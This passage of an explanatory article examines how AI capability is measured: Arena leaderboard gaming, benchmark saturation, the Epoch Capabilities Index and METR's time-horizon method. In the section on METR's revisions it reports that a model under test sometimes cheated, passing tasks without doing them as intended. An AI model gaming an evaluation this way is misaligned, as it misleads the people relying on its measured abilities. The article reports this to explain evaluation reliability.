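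The Arena also gave some companies far more data than others. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the requests and votes. In an experiment, Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from none to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. We can think of a score as the sum of three parts:

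score = ability + skill specific to this test + luck

If nobody is trying to raise the score, differences between models' scores mostly reflect ability. Once a high score helps to sell a product, developers have a reason to raise whichever part of it is easiest to raise. Submitting 27 versions of a model increases the part due to luck, and training on Arena data increases the part due to skill specific to the test. Pursuing high scores ahead of real ability is common enough to have a name, "benchmaxxing". It can also happen without any intention to cheat. Bean and colleagues point out that when many researchers work on the same benchmark, the methods that survive are those that suit it. New questions don't prevent these problems, which affect Arena even though its users write new ones every day.

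Companies make similar choices when they announce a model. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the Astra announcement and found that several scores had changed after publication. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Fable 5.1's score on Tier 4 went from 87.8% (36 of 41 problems) to 78% (32 problems) and then to 83% (34 problems).

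On the earlier assumption that Fable 5.1 also failed the problem Astra missed, Astra's lead was four problems, then eight, then six. If two models were equally good, one would lead by four, with the other solving no problem it missed, about one time in eight. A lead of eight on the same terms would happen less than one time in a hundred. The strength of the evidence therefore depended on what time someone read the page. OpenAI also raised Astra's coding score from 57.7% to 57.9%. By the formula above, detecting a difference that small would take nearly half a million tasks.

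The changes weren't all in OpenAI's favour, and the company said that most scores vary by a few points depending on the model version, the harness and the run. But it also said in the announcement that each score is the maximum at any level of reasoning effort. On ARC-AGI-3, the reported score is the best of six settings, and "high" beat "maximum" by 1.3 points, which may well be luck. Researchers at Stanford complained that the technical document for Astra didn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test, which is needed to calculate an error bar.

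Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every score permanently and limit each company to about three private versions at a time. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI wants companies that revise a score to say what changed in the test. Tests by outsiders such as ARC Prize and Epoch AI are a stronger safeguard, because the developer no longer decides which run to report. But outsiders can only test the model they receive. Meta denied reports that its Llama 4 scores came from an internal version the public couldn't use, and Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results.

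### When the scores reach the top

A benchmark is *saturated* when its top scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates systems. On ImageNet, the best score was 91% in 2021 and rose by only 0.1 points in 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023). On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on dozens of subjects, Lee reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, but GPT-4.1 reached only 90.2% two years later. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so the real maximum is around 93%. Someone who saw only the last few scores might have concluded that AI progress had stalled.

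FrontierMath Tier 4 went through the same stages much faster. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, and Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, 14 months after launch.

Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 original Tier 4 problems and removed seven, so the first and last scores come from different tests. The leading model of July 2025 scored 5%, which was two or three problems. To put a rough limit on the effect of the changes, suppose it had also solved all 12 corrected problems and lost those marks only because of the errors. It would then have solved at most 15 of the remaining 43, or about 35%. Even on this very generous assumption, the score rose by more than 60 points, so most of the gain can't have come from the corrections.

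Tier 4 can't show much further progress, because a perfect model would beat Astra by only one problem. The usual margin-of-error formula is also unreliable for scores this high, because it gives a range that extends past 100%. The Wilson interval, a better method, puts Astra's success rate on problems of this kind between about 87% and nearly 100%, so a model that fails one such problem in eight could get the same score as one that almost never fails.

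When a benchmark is saturated, models have mastered its tasks, but those tasks may cover only part of the ability it is named after. OpenAI presents ARC-AGI-3 as saturated too. ARC Prize said at the benchmark's launch that a perfect score would not prove that general intelligence had arrived, and it still says so because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. Astra also has 37 points left to gain in the Standard harness.

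The usual response is to write a harder test. MMLU's lead author helped produce Humanity's Last Exam in early 2025. The best model scored 13.4% on it then, and the best score had risen to 44.7% by April 2026. The new exam can separate models that all score about 90% on MMLU, but Lee points out that a model's scores on the two tests don't show how much harder the new one is.

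## How can many tests be combined into one scale?

To find out how much harder one test is than another, we need models that have taken both. With enough overlap, a statistical method can place dozens of tests on one scale, along with every model that took a few of them. The best-known such scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), gives each model a single score. It ranks models released years apart fairly well, but it is much less clear how much ability a point represents.

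### Why one test can't cover several years

A benchmark can't separate the best models if it is saturated, or the weaker ones if it is too hard. Ho, Denain and colleagues point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable.

A benchmark stays useful for longer if its tasks vary more in difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that are equally hard on average. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, a model has to gain about 35 ECI points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, it needs only about 13. The best models have recently gained about 14 points a year, so they cross that range in about a year on ARC-AGI and about two and a half years on WeirdML.

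Averaging scores across benchmarks doesn't put models on one scale, because different models have been tested on different benchmarks. A model from 2023 tested only on easy benchmarks may have a higher average than a much better model tested only on hard ones. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores there would be if every model had been tested on every benchmark.

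Retesting every old model would fill the gaps, but it is expensive and, as METR found, sometimes impossible. When the testing company Artificial Analysis updated its index in 2026, it re-scored only the newest models. Globaia's *The Acceleration*, a set of charts about AI, then switched to the ECI because the updated index no longer went back to 2023.

### Linking tests through the models that took both

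Schools have the same problem when pupils sit different exams. If some pupils sit both papers and do much worse on the second, the second is harder, and examiners can allow for this when they compare pupils who sat only one. Item response theory, which researchers developed for educational testing, turns this idea into a formula. Epoch AI uses it with models in place of pupils:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

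*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. As capability rises, the expected score follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve from 0% to 100%, and a larger *α* makes the curve steeper.

Suppose model A takes an easy test and a hard one, while model B takes only the hard one. Both tests have a slope of 0.1.

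| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88% | 27% |
| Model B | Not taken | 73% |

Rearranging the formula converts a score *s* into a distance between model and test:

*C* − *D* = ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) / *α*

Model A is 20 points above the easy test and 10 below the hard one, so the hard test is 30 points harder. Model B is 10 points above the hard test, so it is 20 points above A and 40 above the easy test. The formula predicts that B would score 98% on the easy test, which anyone with access to B can check. The 20-point gap between the models corresponds to a difference in scores of 46 percentage points on the hard test but only 10 on the easy one.

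The example takes the slopes as known, but Epoch AI has to estimate every capability, difficulty and slope together, looking for values that make the actual scores likely. It also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near 0% or 100% carry little information. The calculation uses no release dates or training compute, so nothing in it forces newer models to score higher.

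Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale's zero or unit, so someone has to choose them. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For the ECI, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If A and B were those two models, the easy test would have a difficulty of 110 and the hard test 140.

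Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the paper and employs two of its five authors. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index itself as an independent product, and the index's code is public.

### From GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.2

The first six scores below come from Epoch AI's September 2026 data. Epoch AI published Astra's score separately that month, and the last score comes from Globaia's chart of Epoch AI's data.

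| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1 to 161.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | – |

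The two fixed models have no interval because the others' intervals describe their positions relative to these two.

From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the best score rose 23.8 points in 2.4 years, or about 10 points a year. From GPT-5 to Astra, it rose 17 points in 13 months, or about 16 a year. Ending with Fable 5.2 instead of Astra raises the second rate to about 19, so a rate calculated from two models depends heavily on which two are used. Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year comes from a line fitted to all the record-setting models from September 2024 to mid-2026, so it depends less on any one of them.

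A model's score can change after its release, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when it adds results. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported scores of 161 for Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By September they were 162.5 and 161.7. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 154.0 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* to 153.1 in the September data. These changes are small, but they matter more when calculating a rate over a short period. From GPT-5 to Fable 5, the rate is 13 points a year using the June score and 15 using the September score.

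The start of the series is less certain. GPT-4's score has been listed as 125.8 and 126.2, but Globaia lists it as 122. That could be a later recalculation, or Globaia may have used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which scored 121.9 in September. Starting from 122 would raise the rate of increase between GPT-4 and GPT-5 from 10 points a year to nearly 12.

The statistical uncertainty is larger than these revisions. Across Fable 5's 90% interval, the rate since GPT-5 could be anywhere from 11 to 19 points a year. Comparisons between periods should at least use scores from the same edition of the index, so that a recalculation isn't mistaken for a change in the pace of progress.

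### Does a point always mean the same amount?

Epoch AI says that absolute ECI values are meaningless by themselves. GPT-5 scores 19% higher than GPT-4 on the ECI and 66% higher on the scale in the paper, and these percentages differ only because the two scales have different zeros. It is therefore meaningless to call one model "twice as capable" as another based on either scale.

Epoch AI does claim that the scale is linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This is the claim that critics dispute. The benchmark scores don't establish it, because we can stretch the scale and still make exactly the same predictions. Suppose we give every model and benchmark a "strength" that doubles with every 10 ECI points:

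*S* = 2^(*C*/10) for a model, *T* = 2^(*D*/10) for a benchmark

The formula for the expected score then becomes

expected score = *S*^*k* / (*S*^*k* + *T*^*k*), where *k* = 10*α* / ln 2

This is the same model in different units, so it fits every score just as well. If GPT-4 has a strength of 1, GPT-5 has about 5 and Astra about 17. The step from GPT-5 to Astra is smaller than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the ECI (17 points against 24), but nearly three times as large in units of strength. A steady gain of 14 ECI points a year multiplies strength by 2.6 each year, so a straight line on an ECI chart is not evidence against exponential progress.

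One defence of the ECI's units is that they correspond to odds of success, the expected share of right answers divided by the expected share of wrong ones. On a given benchmark, each extra 10 points multiplies the odds by the same factor wherever the model starts, but that factor varies by benchmark. It is 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI. Even if every benchmark had the same factor, doubling the odds of answering maths questions correctly need not mean doubling mathematical ability.

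The choice of tests also affects the trend. People write new benchmarks to challenge upcoming models, and many recent ones focus on maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, skills that developers have trained their models hard on. As these tests make up more of the index, its measure of general capability shifts towards what new models do best, and scores can rise faster without a matching rise in other abilities. This may explain part of the faster growth in the ECI since 2024.

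The method lets benchmarks differ in difficulty and slope, but it assumes that they all follow the same S-shaped curve. It also has little information to use when a benchmark is new and nearly every model fails it. Ho and colleagues think their estimates for the newest benchmarks were probably too high for this reason.

### Do the predictions answer the objection?

Ho and colleagues defend using a single number mainly by arguing that it predicts benchmark results. Their statistical model explained an average of 81% of the variation between AI models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. These figures measure how well the statistical model matches the scores it was fitted to, which is easier than predicting new ones.

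A stricter check was to predict METR's time horizons from capability. The relationship between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon was fitted on about 60% of the models and tested on the other 40%. Capability explained 85% of the variation. Single benchmarks usually did worse, with a median of 62% across the 18 that had enough data. FrontierMath reached 97%, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon, and a high figure is easy to get with so few.

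This is good evidence that combining tests gives a better ranking than most single tests, but it doesn't settle which units to use. The strength scale predicts every benchmark score exactly as well as the ECI does. The match with time horizons also depends on taking the logarithm of the time horizons first. If we measured ability in hours of work, the same correlation would imply that a straight line on the ECI was exponential growth in ability.

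Agreement between measures is also weaker evidence when they share tests or skills. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares the ECI with three other measures. One, a maths index, includes FrontierMath, which also counts towards the ECI. Another, METR's time horizon, is based mostly on software tasks.

The ECI's units have a practical use in forecasting. If progress follows a fairly straight line on a scale, that makes it convenient for prediction, whether or not its points represent equal amounts of ability. Such predictions have been fairly accurate so far. Ho and colleagues found that a line drawn in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's models. Their 2025 estimate of the trend equals about 13 ECI points a year. Extending that trend from GPT-5 would have predicted a best score of 164 when Astra came out, which was three points too low.

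Some useful comparisons don't need equal units. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 16 July 2026 with an ECI of 157.3. The first model to pass that score was GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, so Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind. Stretching the scale wouldn't change that lag, because it depends only on the order of the scores and the release dates. The order is uncertain, though. Kimi K3's 90% interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which would put it anywhere from under three months to seven months behind.

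### What one number leaves out

Two models with the same ECI can be good at different things. Ho and colleagues compared models' actual scores with those predicted from their overall capability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests models on images as well as text, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found that two numbers explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first is close to general capability. He named the second "Claudiness", a mixture of strong coding with weak vision and maths that is common in Claude models.

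Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model might score 160 in maths and 155 overall, meaning its maths results are typical of a model with an overall score of 160. A highly specialised model can have a low overall ECI and still be excellent in its own field, so someone choosing a coding assistant should look at the software index first.

A single scale is harder to justify when it includes people. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* describes an independent version of the index that adds human results, and acknowledges that putting people and AI on one axis is questionable. This version leaves out eight benchmarks that people find easy. Choices like this affect when a chart shows AI passing human level.

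According to the same post, Epoch AI takes each model's best score on every benchmark, while the independent version treats each reasoning setting as a separate model. A model's ECI may therefore combine results from settings that no user would turn on at the same time.

The choice of benchmarks matters as much as the formula. Epoch AI looks for tests that are varied, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, according to its *FAQ*. Some results come from developers, who may publish only their best. To limit this bias, Epoch AI adds results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad results. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, train for particular benchmarks more aggressively than other developers. If so, the gap between open and closed models is larger than it appears in the index.

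The method treats each benchmark as one score, however many questions it contains, so the way questions are grouped into benchmarks can affect the result. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would give it roughly twice the weight, even though the questions and answers stayed the same. Ho and colleagues suggest working with individual questions instead, but question-level results aren't available for many benchmarks.

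Using different tests also changes the scale, even with the same formula. According to *Epoch AI*, an online reference page about the organisation, Anthropic's internal version, the AECI, uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

The ECI favours tasks that a computer can mark. Every benchmark needs a score between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI leaves out rankings based on people's votes between two answers. A test is also useful for linking only if many models have taken it, and automatic marking makes that much cheaper. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their set of benchmarks probably favours maths and reasoning and covers only part of economically useful work. The agents that wrote the two rejected papers could not recognise dead ends in research. If a new model learned to do so, its ECI might hardly change, because few of the tests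 measure this.

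## What does the length of the tasks AI can complete tell us?

METR's time horizon measures the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate. Most people find hours of human work easier to understand than ECI points. The time horizon is good evidence of how fast systems have improved at well-defined software tasks, but much weaker evidence of how long a job anyone can safely hand over to them.

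### Timing people, then testing systems

Kwa, West and colleagues set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They assembled 170 tasks, nearly all in software or machine learning. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names, take a person a few seconds. One task of about an hour is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster.

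They then timed people on these tasks, in over 800 attempts that took 2,529 hours in total. The testers were professionals with about five years' experience on average, who knew the field but not the particular code. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. For 21 of the tasks, the researchers had no human times and estimated the length themselves.

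Next the researchers ran each AI system about eight times on each task and marked every run as a success or a failure. For tasks scored on a sliding scale, they set a pass mark based on what people achieved. On the seven hardest machine-learning tasks, the pass mark was the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

Finally, they fitted a curve to each system's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

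Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the system's time horizon and *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success.

This is the formula behind the ECI, with the logarithm of the horizon as the capability and the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. But Epoch AI infers a test's difficulty from how AI models score on it, while METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes people. METR's unit is therefore easy to understand, but it works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI.

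Tasks that take humans longer are generally harder for AI models. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in how often models succeeded. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data and also finds human time a good guide to difficulty overall, but with a notable kink in the relationship between 2 and 30 minutes. The best models' horizons passed through most of that range between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 in late 2024, so some of the measured growth in those years may reflect the tasks more than improvement in the models.

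### Whose twelve hours?

Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours refers to how long the tasks would take a person. Many people take it to mean how long the model can work unattended, but *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out that the two are different. An agent may finish a 12-hour task in minutes, or run for days and fail, as the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues did.

A system with a 12-hour horizon may also be much more likely to succeed at some 12-hour tasks than at others. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that AI struggles with some things that people do quickly, such as simple spatial reasoning, and quickly does some things that would take people an extremely long time. A 50% success rate can therefore come from a system that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest.

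### What a shallow curve means for reliability

On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two numbers are enough to reconstruct its curve. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. At 50% the odds are even and the logarithm is zero. From 27 minutes to 289 minutes is log₂(289/27) = 3.42 doublings, so

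slope = 1.386 / 3.42 ≈ 0.4 per doubling of task length

Each doubling of a task's length therefore cuts the odds of success by about a third. If the success rate is 50% at one length, it is 40% at twice that length.

This curve is shallow, so a small gain in reliability requires much shorter tasks. To succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, Opus 4.5 needs tasks about one-eleventh as long. For 95% success, the curve implies tasks of about two minutes. Kwa and colleagues warn that their data are too limited to measure horizons at such high success rates with confidence, so two minutes is only a rough estimate.

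The shape of the curve matters even more for long tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* considers a simpler rule, in which an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute that the task would take a person. Its chance of success would then halve with every 289 minutes added to the task's length.

| Human time for the task | Success on METR's fitted curve | Success with a constant risk of failure |
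|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 87% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 32% |
| 40 hours | 22% | 0.3% |

The two rules have the same 50% horizon, but on a 40-hour task METR's fitted curve predicts success more than once in five attempts, and constant risk predicts it about once in 300. The shallow fit is some evidence against a constant risk, but it isn't conclusive. METR assumed the shape of its curve, and the 27-minute figure comes from that curve, not a separate measurement. Mixing easy and hard tasks of the same length also flattens the curve, even if the risk on each task is constant. The original suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, so it provided little evidence about the task lengths where the two rules differ most.

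### The series and its revisions

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They also read a sample of failed runs to see what had changed. In 12 of its 31 failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. The most common failure for o1 was giving up too early, though it failed on harder tasks than GPT-4 did.

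The January 2026 revision enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 had measured human times. Opus 4.5's horizon rose from 289 minutes to 320. METR attributed the changes in horizons mainly to the new tasks and random noise, and only slightly to its new testing software.

The revision also produced the estimate of an 89-day doubling time since 2024. *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR's earlier evidence of a speed-up in 2024 was based on only six models, and that the choice of tasks may explain some of the faster trend.

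In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling error, lowering its estimates of recent horizons by up to 20%. The correction had little effect on the trend. If the newest horizon fell by 20% and the oldest stayed the same, a doubling time of 89 days measured over two years would lengthen only to about 93 days.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | Original suite |
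| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | January 2026 table |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | January 2026 table |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes | Original suite |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | January 2026 table |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | January 2026 table |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | January suite |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours | January suite |

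The January values in the table are from before the March correction. The last two rows are far less certain than the others, because few tasks in the suite were hard enough for these models. METR (2026) already described the suite as nearly saturated in its February progress report. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, and only 5 of the 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long. METR now regards any value above 16 hours on this suite as unreliable.

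When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes cheated, passing tasks without doing them as intended. METR published three values for the model's horizon, each based on a different way of scoring those runs, and did not consider them robust.

Scoring decisions like this matter more because the curve is shallow. Suppose a system passes half of its 16-hour tasks, but a fifth of those passes are cheating. If METR counts the cheating as failure, the success rate drops to 40%. If the curve has Opus 4.5's slope and the odds of success drop similarly at other lengths, the horizon would halve to 8 hours.

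The series has also risen faster than people who know it well forecast. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software already looked much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had come out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had more than twice its horizon. She did not take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, partly because many of the figures for how long people need to do the long tasks were guesses.

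### The update of November 2026

METR needed longer tasks, as well as tasks that test abilities its automatic scoring could not cover. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported results from both kinds in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the originals, and others that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

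METR relies on estimates for very long tasks because timing people on them takes so much work. In the original study, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the tasks longer than about a minute. If half of all attempts at a 40-hour task fail, and failed attempts take as long as successful ones, getting three successful times requires about 240 hours of skilled work. Timing ten such tasks would take about as many hours as all the timing in the original study. Estimating avoids this work, but if researchers underestimate or overestimate the length of long tasks more than that of short ones, the doubling time will be wrong.

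The horizon has kept growing exponentially on tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's account that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

These figures don't establish whether the pace has changed, because each covers different tasks and a different period. The new doubling time of 3.6 months is shorter than the original chart's, which was about seven months. Faisal and Newsroom America both give the original as four months, which would make the acceleration slight. Compared with January's 89 days, or 2.9 months, the new figure would be a slowdown.

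The level of Astra's horizon is more informative. If the best horizon had doubled every seven months from o3's 110 minutes, it would have reached about ten hours when Astra came out in September 2026. Astra's horizon of a work week is about four times that. Even allowing for the change of tasks, this suggests that progress has been faster than the trend METR first reported.

Models did much worse where success depends on judgment. In one test, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

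The likely reason is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It works well in maths and coding, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply when success is difficult to define or slow to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the Kirgis study, welcomed METR's more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. But he thought a fuller understanding would need much more work.

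These tests measure something important that the time horizon leaves out, but we can learn little about the rate of progress from a result of zero, because a model whose designs are nearly good enough gets the same score as one whose designs are hopeless. It would help to know how many human-designed evaluations METR's staff would consider useful under the same conditions.

### From index points to hours

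When METR has not tested a model, people sometimes estimate its horizon from its ECI score. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb based on the models METR has measured, that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon:

new horizon = old horizon × 2^(gain in ECI / 5)

Astra scores 17 points higher than GPT-5, so at five points per doubling, its 80% horizon should be about 11 times as long. The factor would be 19 at four points per doubling and 7 at six.

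The 50% horizon gives a rough check on the rule. In METR's January table, it rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5, or 5.9 doublings. The ECI rose by 23.8 points between the same two models, or about four points per doubling. Using the lower ECI of 122 that Globaia lists for GPT-4 gives 4.7 points per doubling, so a conversion from ECI scores to hours is better given as a range.

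At five points per doubling, Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year implies a horizon that doubles every 4.3 months. A doubling time of 3.6 months would mean about 17 points a year, close to the actual rate between GPT-5 and Astra. This agreement is reassuring but not independent confirmation, because the points-per-doubling conversion comes from METR's own horizons.

The conversion is least reliable for the newest models, which are the ones people most want to use it for. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal index to estimate that the most powerful models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That is well beyond the 16 hours that METR's January suite could measure. The estimate is also for tasks like METR's, and companies' records of their own research work give far shorter horizons.

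### Who METR timed, and on what

Nathan Witkin, a critic of METR's chart, argues that METR timed too few people and that those people don't represent the programmers who would otherwise do the work. The original study's figures support his first point, with 286 successful attempts at about 82 of the longer tasks, an average of three or four per task.

METR's data also support the second point. On a small set of jobs from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times predicted, and less often than the maintainers' times predicted. If the same ratio held for the tasks in the suite, a 12-hour task would take someone who knew the code 40 minutes to 2.4 hours. An employer with experienced staff should expect AI to handle shorter jobs than the headline figure suggests.

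A bias in the other direction makes time horizons too short. METR bases a task's length only on successful attempts, so it leaves out a person who works for eight hours and gives up. If METR could include the time such people would have needed to finish, some tasks would be longer, and so would the horizons of the systems that complete them.

Kwa and colleagues found a case where errors in human times probably distorted the doubling time. They applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, using estimates of how long each repair would take an engineer who knew the code. The horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The estimates were too short, especially for the easiest repairs, which made the weaker models' horizons too short and progress look faster than it was.

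METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) acknowledges that its estimates depend on which tasks and people it uses, and expresses confidence only that horizons double between one and four times a year. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months equals 3.3 doublings a year, which is near the top of that range.

Witkin's other objection is that the tasks are artificial. To test this, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar pace on both. This is good evidence against the claim that progress happens only on tidy tasks, but a weaker answer to Witkin, because even the messiest of these tasks were scored automatically. METR accepts that real tasks rarely are, and that they often involve other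 people and limited resources. The judgment tests in November are a better check, and their results support his objection.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software. The first objection matters more for the level of ability than for the rate of progress. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. METR also has a practical reason to use 50%, because a 99% horizon would depend on rare failures, and a few faulty tasks could change it completely. But someone who can't check an agent's work needs to know about those rare failures, and neither the 50% nor the 80% horizon gives a usable estimate of them.

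METR largely agrees with Marcus about software. Kwa and colleagues report that horizons can differ by a large factor between fields, and their forecasts concern only software tasks. A work-week horizon therefore doesn't mean that AI can do a week of a lawyer's or a biologist's work, or even all of a programmer's, since programmers spend much of their week deciding what to build and agreeing on it with other people.

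### Extrapolating to a month of work

Kwa and colleagues extended their original trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. They expected AI to reach it between mid-2028 and mid-2031, or as early as 2027 if the faster pace of 2024 and 2025 continued. The early date now looks more plausible. Astra's horizon was about 40 hours in September 2026, and two doublings at 3.6 months each would bring the horizon to nearly 167 hours in spring 2027.

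Even a large overestimate of AI's current time horizon would not add much to the time AI needs to reach a given task length, if growth continued. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, AI would need 3.3 more doublings, or about two years at seven months per doubling and one year at 3.6 months. An error in the growth rate would matter more, especially over longer periods. *The Customer Is the Builder* extends METR's trend to tasks of 2,000 hours, a working year, and warns that its error bands reflect only the choice of models, not the uncertainty in METR's tasks.

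Kwa and colleagues chose a one-month horizon partly because new employees take about that long to become useful. An agent with that horizon might likewise be able to learn what it needs about a company. But METR gives its tasks to people and agents without inside knowledge, and each task has to contain everything needed to complete it. A month-long task of this kind would show that an agent can finish a large, well-specified project, but would not test whether it can work out what a company needs when nobody has written it down.

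## Do gains on tests appear in real work?

Evidence as of late 2026 points to real gains from AI at work, but much smaller ones than test scores suggest. This evidence comes from controlled trials, records of what agents did, surveys of workers, and counts of their activity. The figures that are easiest to collect usually look the most impressive.

### A slowdown that felt like a speed-up

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known trial, which METR ran in early 2025. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 tasks of about two hours each that they needed to do anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used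 Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

If the programmers had chosen when to use AI, they would probably have used it on the jobs that suited it best. Comparing times would then have mixed the effect of AI with the differences between the jobs.

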